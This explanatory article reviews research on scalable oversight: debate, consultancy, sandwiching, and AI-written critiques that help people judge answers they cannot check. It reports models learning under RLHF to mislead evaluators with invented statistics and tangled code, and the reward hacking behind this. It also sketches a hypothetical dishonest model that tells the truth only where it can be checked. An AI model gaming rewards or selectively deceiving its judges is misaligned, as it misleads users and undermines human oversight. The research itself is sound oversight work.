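# Debate and assisted labelling: how people judge AI answers they cannot fully check

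## Why people cannot check some AI answers, and the two kinds of help proposed

Debate and assisted labelling are two ways to help a person judge an AI system's answer when they cannot fully check it. For example, someone with no medical training might have to rate a chatbot's advice on drug doses. In assisted labelling, the person consults an AI assistant or reads another AI model's criticism of the answer. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the person picks the winner. Both are methods of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably judge the output unaided.

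People may be unable to check an answer because they lack the knowledge, as in the medical case, or because they lack the time. Most educated adults can check an answer about a 5,000-word story, but they need 15 to 30 minutes to read the story first. A long proof can be more than even an expert can follow in one pass. These limits matter more because AI developers use people's ratings to train their models, not only to record opinions.

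### How a rating becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from labellers, people whose ratings are used to train or evaluate a model. A labeller might be a contractor who reads two summaries of a news article and marks the better one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual process, in which labellers compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then optimises the first model against those predictions. RLHF assumes that people can recognise a good output, but developers seldom test this. The same paper cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology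 sections gave no figures on how much the labellers agreed with one another.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure as RLHF, but uses the probability that a capable language model, rather than a person, prefers one output to another for a given prompt. The aim is to save money. According to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLAIF seems able to match RLHF on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower price, but it inherits many of the same problems. AI judges also have their own biases, such as favouring an answer for its length or its position on the page.

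In both methods the reward is only a proxy for correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: what the developer wants (the program works), what a person with limited time approves (the program looks as if it works), and the automatic imitation of that approval used in training. Training directly optimises only the third, and the other two may not rise with it. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a higher reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is assigned instead of by doing the task better. In one well-known case, a boat in a video game circled and hit the same target repeatedly to collect points.

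Anyone watching the boat can see that something has gone wrong, but reward hacking is harder to notice when the errors are in people's own judgment. Labellers tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model learns this tendency, and training then produces longer and more assertive answers whether or not they are right. Correct answers still get more reward when labellers can tell right from wrong, but otherwise the ratings mostly reflect how persuasive an answer is, so training makes answers more persuasive.

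### An experiment on misleading answers, and its critics

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY reading dataset and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS collection. Both models, Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder, had seven billion parameters and are long out of date.

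For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The "task-specific" one imitated people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages. The "general" one came from ChatbotArena, a site where visitors compare the outputs of two chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot, human evaluators had also relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average.

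The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question and access to the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups evaluated outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
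|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two options. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the errors. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with invented statistics that sounded authoritative. Its incorrect programs also became more tangled, and they passed the tests that evaluators thought to write.

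For a while this was the standard evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Then, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training run had cut each story to a few hundred tokens (word fragments). In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. When the model could not know the answer and the reward model could not check it, training could only make the answers sound more convincing.

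Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task under the general reward with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the cuts to the stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking did not return, which suggests that the original effect depended on more than the cuts. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups, but they found that the programming run had also cut off roughly a third of its problem descriptions.

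Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that such cuts are common outside the few companies that can afford to train on long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long document. This setup is a fair model of some labelling work but a poor one of a standard training pipeline, which the original paper claimed to study, so the paper's percentages don't show how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critics still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

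### More output than people can review

By 2026 the volume of AI output had become a difficulty in itself. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. After ten months the company was close to the target. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. The rate at which developers had to undo or repair changes stayed flat, so there is no sign that worse code got through. The study covered only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

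Answers in mathematics can be even harder to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reported that researchers expect checking the rest could take years. About 300 of the results have formal versions that a computer can verify, so people don't have to follow those proofs, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Even experts may be unable to check the others. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians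 in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

### The protocols and their baselines

The examples in this table all concern one question: can a patient safely take two particular medicines together?

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right or which debater wins | A patient with no medical training decides whether to believe the answer |
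| Critic | A model that looks for flaws in another model's answer; in some debates it is the second debater | A second model points out that the answer ignores the patient's kidney disease |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides between them | One model argues "safe", the other argues "dangerous", and the patient chooses |
| Consultancy | A single model argues for an assigned answer, usually the wrong one half the time | A coin toss obliges the model to argue "safe", and the patient questions it |
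| Open consultancy | A single model argues for the answer it chose itself | The model settles on "dangerous" and defends that answer to the patient |
| Sandwiching | An experiment with a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts: non-experts supervise it, and experts check the result | Patients question the model and settle on an answer, which pharmacists then mark |

An assistant or critic helps only to the extent that the judge can tell its good advice from its bad. Debate is supposed to make this easier, because debaters have a reason not to lie if they know their opponent can expose it. The drawback is that one side may have to defend a falsehood as well as it can. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, consider this an advantage for research, because even a normally helpful model then behaves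 like a capable and misleading one, which gives the judge a realistic test.

Consultancy is mainly a baseline for debate. A judge who hears from a well-informed model has more to go on than one who hears nothing, so experimenters want to compare debate with a setup in which the judge hears from such a model without an opponent. Open consultancy is closer to how people use chatbots. Sandwiching tests any of these methods while experts can still tell whether the judge was right. In practice, researchers often replace the experts with questions that have an answer key.

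Despite its similar name, "multi-agent debate" is a different technique, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then usually vote. It aims to improve the group's answer, and no outside judge has to decide which model to believe. A gain in accuracy from multi-agent debate is therefore not evidence that a person who cannot check an answer would recognise the right one.

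### Two uses: training a model and checking an answer

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two possible uses of such a protocol. It can supply the reward during training, or catch a false answer from a finished model before someone relies on it.

Training a model to be honest depends on whether the judge rewards honesty more than lying. Sudhir and colleagues measure this with the agent score difference. This is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for that one. If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the honest model gets the higher reward. This judge makes many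 mistakes but still rewards honesty more on average. However, further training may lead the model to find questions and styles of argument for which the judge rewards lying more.

An average is less useful to a person judging a single answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, therefore ask for a limit on the chance of accepting any particular false claim, whatever the model argues. Their example is a conference organiser checking a schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule has at least a 1 in 20 chance of failing. More checks raise the chance of catching a fault, but each one also gives a tired organiser another chance to reject a sound schedule by mistake.

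### Three measures of success

Experiments on these protocols report different measures of accuracy, which are easy to confuse. The judge's accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right. The trained model's accuracy is how often the model answers correctly after training on such verdicts. The gain over believing the model is the judge's accuracy minus the accuracy of someone who accepts every answer the model selects.

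On the reading task under the general reward, the judges' accuracy, calculated from the error rates that Wen and colleagues report, fell from 59.2% to 51.8% during RLHF. The model's accuracy hardly changed, at roughly 52% before and 50% after. The judges' gain over simply believing the model therefore shrank from about 7 percentage points to about 2.

The stronger a model is, the harder it is for a judge to do better than simply believing it. When Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who accepted every answer would therefore score over 90%, but would provide no oversight and would do badly once the model had a reason to deceive. A protocol that is no more accurate than believing the model offers little to users of today's mostly truthful models,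 though it may still be useful against a dishonest one.

Consultancy is much easier to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer, whereas a judge in a debate always hears the case for the right one. In a small trial by Sudhir and colleagues, with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, consultancy gave the model less incentive to be truthful than having the judge decide without hearing any argument. When debate beats consultancy, part of the margin may come from the harm that a lone, misleading consultant does.

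## Non-experts helped by an unreliable chat assistant

The simplest way to help a judge is to let them talk to the model. The judge asks whatever they like, the assistant answers, sometimes wrongly, and the judge decides. This is close to open consultancy. A 2022 trial gave encouraging results, but later work has made them look weaker, mainly because a person can score well with such an assistant without checking anything it tells them.

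### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

The design of that trial comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), a forum post by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra began with GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. It had been trained on so much medical writing that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded. A program that plays Go can be scored by whether it wins, but advice, summaries and stories have no automatic score, so someone has to judge them.

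Cotra proposed practising on tasks where experts can still judge the answers, which she called sandwiching. The goal is to help non-experts reproduce the experts' judgments. In one of her examples, software engineers first train a coding model with their own demonstrations and feedback, and people who cannot code then try to match the result. In another, people who barely know French supervise translation between French and English. Cotra expected the non-experts to need several kinds of help, such as models that explain technical terms or a way to split a problem among many people. In the comments on her post, she agreed that experts must stay out of the non-experts' training process entirely, because the method is meant to work without expert knowledge.

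One commenter doubted that the problem would be solved, giving the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner cannot judge the lawyer's draft, the lawyer does not know exactly what the owner wants, and centuries of practice have not produced a good solution.

Sandwiching also stops being possible once a model is better than every expert. Cotra argued that a method that had worked in several domains, and for people of different ability levels, would probably keep working as models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That depends on why the method worked. People might continue to succeed if they had been catching the model's mistakes, but if they had relied on knowing things the model did not, their advantage would shrink as the model learned more.

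### The 2022 trial

In Bowman and colleagues' simplified version of the proposal, participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of experts. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

The first task used MMLU, a collection of four-option questions taken largely from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. Many of the questions need specialist knowledge. The second task used questions from the QuALITY reading dataset with a five-minute limit, which was too short for reading the story. The limit made competent readers non-experts on the story, an idea that a commenter had suggested under Cotra's post.

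The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. One person in each group scored far higher than the rest without any help, with 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model, so they did not count as non-experts in the sense that sandwiching requires, and Bowman and colleagues excluded them. They suspected unusual talents for trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. The published results rest on the remaining four people per task, and the exclusions make it harder to see cases in which the assistant does not help.

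Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The QuALITY instructions warned that anyone who simply asked the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters right, and set a target of 80 or 90%. They suggested asking for quotations from the story and searching the text to confirm that these were real, asking for the best arguments for and against each option, and asking the assistant to criticise its own replies. Because the assistant tended to stick to its mistakes, participants could press a button to clear its memory of the conversation and start again.

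Participants saw the correct answer after every question. This helped them learn which tactics worked, but a real supervisor would have no such feedback. The feedback does not seem to have mattered much, as accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

For comparison, the researchers had the model answer alone in three ways: answering directly, answering after seeing five sample questions with their answers, and writing out its reasoning 20 times, with a reward model picking the best attempt. They also combined the four participants' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident the answers were and how often they were right. The expert figures are estimates from earlier publications.

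| Condition | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model, after five examples | 61.9% | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
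| People with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

People using the assistant scored about ten points above the model's best result on both tasks, a fairly large gain over simply believing the model. With 100 questions per condition, the choice of questions alone could shift a score by about four points, which is too little to explain the gap on both tasks. The assisted participants still scored well below the experts.

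The participants were also overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and about one in five of those answers was wrong.

In one published conversation, a participant had to identify which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant used a tactic that others had found helpful, putting options to the assistant as separate true-or-false statements and restarting it in between. The assistant rejected both "laissez-faire" and "authoritarian", and one reply named the democratic group as the most productive. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". The tactic had exposed a contradiction, since one reply placed authoritarian leadership in the middle and the other placed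 it last. The participant either missed this warning sign or did not know what to make of it.

### What the transcripts suggest

Participants thought the way they questioned the assistant helped them. On MMLU, they learned to trust it on isolated facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them first. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations or searched the story for unusual words the assistant had mentioned.

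Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this account against the transcripts, which Bowman had given them. On MMLU, longer conversations were more likely to end in wrong answers, the opposite of what one might expect if questioning the assistant exposes its errors. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Each additional turn was associated with 7% lower odds of being right, and accuracy was highest when the participant had not consulted the assistant. People who restarted the assistant at least once were also less likely to be right. The same patterns appeared in a repeat trial that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

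Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest. This would explain some of the gain on MMLU even if participants had no skill at spotting errors. But the evidence is indirect. People ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so long conversations could have helped and still ended in more errors than short conversations about easy questions. The transcripts do not show how each participant would have answered the same question with less discussion, so they cannot be used to determine whether the long conversations helped.

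On QuALITY, accuracy showed no relationship to conversation length in either the original trial or the repeat. Participants also could not have known the answers in advance, because the questions were about stories they had never read. The ten-point gain on that task is therefore better evidence that people were checking what the assistant told them. They had the story in front of them and could quickly search it to see whether a quotation was genuine.

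### How deferring can beat both the person and the model

A made-up example shows how much a person can gain by deferring to a model. Suppose someone faces 100 four-option questions, knows the answers to 40 and has no idea about the other 60. Alone, they get the 40 right and guess 15 of the rest correctly, for a score of 55. A model that is right 65% of the time, on both kinds of question, scores 65. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, they get 40 + 39 = 79. Without examining any of the model's arguments, they score 24 points more than they would alone and 14 more than the model.

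Now replace the model with one that is right 95% of the time.

| Out of 100 questions | Model right 65% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55 | 55 |
| Model alone | 65 | 95 |
| Person who defers when unsure | 79 | 97 |
| Model errors avoided because the person knew the answer | 14 | 2 |
| Model errors accepted on the other questions | 21 | 3 |

The score rises to 97, but the person's contribution falls from 14 points to 2. With either model, the person catches none of the errors on the 60 deferred questions. If the person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m*, the team scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, which is *k*(1 − *m*) more than the model scores alone. This gain shrinks as the model improves, and as the questions get harder and the person knows fewer of the answers.

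The example slightly overstates the strategy's benefit because it assumes that the model does equally well on both kinds of question, while people and models often find the same questions easy. If the model were right on 80% of the questions the person knew and 55% of the others, it would still score 65% overall, but the team would score only 73%. Both this figure and the example's are close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured on MMLU, so deference alone could produce a gain of about that size.

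A dishonest model would make matters worse. If it could predict what the person knew, it could answer those 40 questions truthfully and give false answers only among the other 60. Every answer the person could check would then be correct, which would give them good reason to trust the model more.

### An experiment with questions people did not know

To tell whether people are checking answers or deferring to the assistant, researchers need questions on which people know very little. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with such questions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of their paper, describes both in full.

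The first experiment had 192 participants from the recruitment site Prolific. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could question GPT-3.5 freely but could not use the web. The researchers told them the assistant was right most of the time but not always, and passed on the tactics Bowman's participants had recommended. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before they began to chat.

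Before getting help, participants were right 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With the assistant they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. Participants scored 73% if they had seen the paired arguments and 69% if they had not. The 73% was not significantly different from the model's score, and the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments.

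Questioning the model helped participants somewhat in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On average, the odds they gave to its original answer grew about 4.5 times when it was right and 2.2 times when it was wrong. Participants ended up with the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, one for each participant. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from several replies, so their questioning overcame about one in five of the model's errors. But the overall score implies that they also failed to back the correct answer on roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right, so they lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

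When the model's original answer was wrong, the paired arguments did help participants, who were right more often if they had read a case for each side. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result still needs confirmation. Participants who saw both sides were also less well calibrated overall, meaning that the probabilities they gave matched the correct answers less well. The model was right on three questions out of four, and doubting it was of little help on those.

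The researchers also hoped to learn from the best questioners. They promised some participants a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 improved by ten percentage points on 72 new questions after being shown that participant's conversations as examples. The promise had no measurable effect on accuracy, and nobody earned the bonus. One participant came close, raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That participant's conversations were unusually long, and Recchia and colleagues think that imitating them mainly gave the model more opportunity to revise its answer.

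### Twenty minutes of research per answer

The Prolific participants may have had too little time and nothing outside the chat to check against. In the second experiment, participants had more time and could check outside sources. They were 106 British freelancers recruited through Upwork and paid $17.50 for each of 48 two-option questions, spread over several weeks. The questions again covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, but the Lojban questions were now about translation.

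For each question, participants first recorded how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer and its reasoning from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They knew that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time"; 36 of the 48 were correct. They revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without other AI systems, and gave a final verdict. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for instance, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options.

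The research questions made no significant difference: people who had them scored 73%, and people who did not scored 74%. Scores varied so little within each group that a benefit of more than two or three points is unlikely, at least with guidance of this quality. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse, 72% against 74%. The gap disappeared among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

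Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting GPT-4's answer. They also did no better than a separate group of ten people who researched the same questions without AI help and averaged 73%. Scores in this small group ranged from 50% to almost 90%, and its two best members beat all 106 assisted participants. The assisted participants' scores clustered closely around GPT-4's own, as they would if most people ended up following it. The group of ten is too small to show that the AI answer held good researchers back, but the results give no sign that the answer helped people on average.

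The most worrying result is that participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's 12 wrong answers after their research than after first reading them, despite the bonus.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Participants' explanations show how a search could strengthen an error. Several had looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and concluded that it must be right. One who struggled to follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". An answer about evidence law can be wrong even if every definition in it is correct, and a layperson who confirms the definitions may feel that they have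 confirmed the conclusion.

The research questions may have added to the problem. Specialists reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The questions gave people things to look up but, unlike a critique, did not identify possible mistakes in the answer.

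### How far the null results reach

Recchia and colleagues caution that their results, which cover two simple forms of help on two-option questions, support few conclusions about scalable oversight in general. They did not test multi-round debates. Specialists might have judged the same answers much better than laypeople did, and better research questions might have helped. Some participants may also have put in less effort than the researchers hoped.

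The models are also old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes on such questions. That would raise the scores of people who defer to the model, but it would not make the remaining mistakes easier to find. Many of the successes in the first experiment depended on catching GPT-3.5 in a contradiction, which would not work with a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

The experiments show that open consultancy, in which a model defends its own choice of answer, is a strong baseline. Earlier trials with human judges compared debate with ordinary consultancy, which is easier to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a frontier model. They recommend that researchers use this comparison more often.

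They also point out that the model's answer can bias a judge who hasn't read it. A person who is asked to check a claim made by a highly regarded system may guess what the system said, or assume that it is probably right, before any oversight begins. A judge could bring the same expectation to a debate.

### Over-reliance in other human–AI experiments

According to Recchia and colleagues, an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. By that measure, the teams did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. The team usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, so the average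 loss may not hold for newer systems.

This pattern fits most of the oversight results. In the experiments on law, surgery and Lojban, the AI was much better than an unaided layperson, and the assisted participants did no better than the AI alone. On MMLU, the average participant scored 57.2%, as did the model when asked directly. They probably knew different things, and that is when it helps most for participants to answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest.

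QuALITY is the exception. The model scored more than ten points higher than unaided readers, yet readers who used it beat its best score by another ten. People in the Upwork experiment also had sources to consult, but the results may differ because the two tasks required different kinds of checking. A reader can find a quotation in a story within seconds and see whether it answers the question, whereas a layperson who finds a page on hearsay still has to work out whether an exception applies.

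How the assistant presents its help matters too. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and co-authors, who found that fixed explanations, which the user cannot question, generally made people trust an AI system too much and so harmed the results of human-AI teams. Teams also did worse when people saw the AI's answer and reasons before they tried the problem themselves. Bowman's participants had reached a similar conclusion when they asked for facts and definitions first. Forming an opinion beforehand is not enough, though. The Upwork participants recorded their own estimates before they saw GPT-4's answer, and their research still made them more confident when that answer was wrong.

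## Labellers helped by written critiques

A critique identifies a specific fault, unlike the research questions in the Upwork experiment, so the labeller can check one claim instead of the whole answer.

Written critiques only save labellers effort if flaws are easier to confirm than to find. In a logic puzzle, for example, a model might have to set nine variables to true or false so that every condition on a long list holds. A labeller has to check the whole list to approve a solution. If a critic points out that the fourth condition fails, the labeller can check that condition alone and reject the solution. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used such puzzles in some of their tests in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They also warn that some criticisms are as hard to judge as the answer itself. An objection to a plan for tackling climate change, for instance, might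 depend on a difficult economic question.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI worked mainly with summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary gave a medieval kingdom as the setting, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. They collected summaries and critiques from labellers and trained language models to imitate them, without reinforcement learning.

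They then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. The critiques helped labellers find about 50% more flaws overall, and more in each of the three kinds of summary. The work took only slightly longer.

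Labellers might have been accepting wrong criticisms, so the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge which criticisms were valid and whether the labellers had found the hidden flaw.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
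| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid criticisms barely changed, so the longer lists contained more real flaws. But most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions. The task was also fairly easy, since labellers needed ten minutes at most. The trial therefore shows that critiques make people more thorough, but not that they help with answers people cannot judge alone. Saunders and colleagues had first tried asking labellers to compare answers, but found this harder to work with. They chose flaw-finding partly because they expected it to be the task where a benefit would be easiest to measure.

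### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

A more capable model may make subtler mistakes, which its own critiques might miss. Saunders and colleagues compared five models and found that as model size increased, the summaries became harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. The trend was less clear on puzzles, and the researchers saw no strong reason to expect it everywhere. Even the best model's critiques were much less helpful than those written by people.

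They also wanted to know whether models could recognise flaws without pointing them out. To find out, they compared three abilities:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer, and the researchers measure its quality.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how serious the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious one is kept.

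If discrimination selects better answers than critique does, the model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to show a person why. Discrimination did better on summaries and logic puzzles, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same at every model size. The model might have learned, for example, that a certain writing style often goes with poor summaries, so the gap does not prove that it knew of particular flaws and left them out. Either way, the labeller gets no help with a flaw that the critic cannot describe.

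### Training a critic on planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review computer code. Training a critic on human ratings brings back the original problem, because labellers may be unable to tell a good critique from a bad one. The OpenAI team addressed this by inserting bugs into the code, so that labellers knew at least one thing a good critique should mention.

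To train CriticGPT, researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into Python programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They asked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts, and the contractors could test their bugs on that critic. The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers based the training reward on these ratings. When the researchers left out the planted bugs, labellers agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics performed much worse.

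The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the bugs, and more than 80% of the time when the bugs had been planted. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the software libraries. The researchers expect that some people could still beat the model.

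In one critique, CriticGPT found a real bug but also made an unjustified complaint. ChatGPT had been asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which anyone can confirm by trying "/safedir2". But it also criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although the request had not mentioned writing to them.

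Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's reward-model score for every passage it criticised, and picked the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced more complete critiques but also more false claims. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

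Some contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT's and more than critiques written by contractors alone. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the contractors' unaided critiques.

### More bugs found, but not necessarily better verdicts

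Every program in the two main evaluations contained a known bug, so neither shows how often a labeller with a critic would reject a sound program. This could matter a lot in practice. If 10 out of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic finds 8 of them but also wrongly reports one in 20 of the 90 sound programs, then 20 of the 28 programs it flags are sound.

| What the labeller does | Bugs missed | Sound programs rejected | Wrong verdicts |
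|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every program | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Believes every criticism | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Dismisses 15 of the 20 invented bugs and no real ones | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Dismisses 15 of the 20 invented bugs and 4 of the 8 real ones | 6 | 5 | 11 |

This made-up critic finds most of the bugs, but a labeller who believes all its criticisms makes more than twice as many mistakes as one who approves every program. Whether the critic helps depends on which criticisms the labeller dismisses. If all 100 programs had bugs and the critic still found 80% of them, believing it would always lead to fewer mistakes than approving every program.

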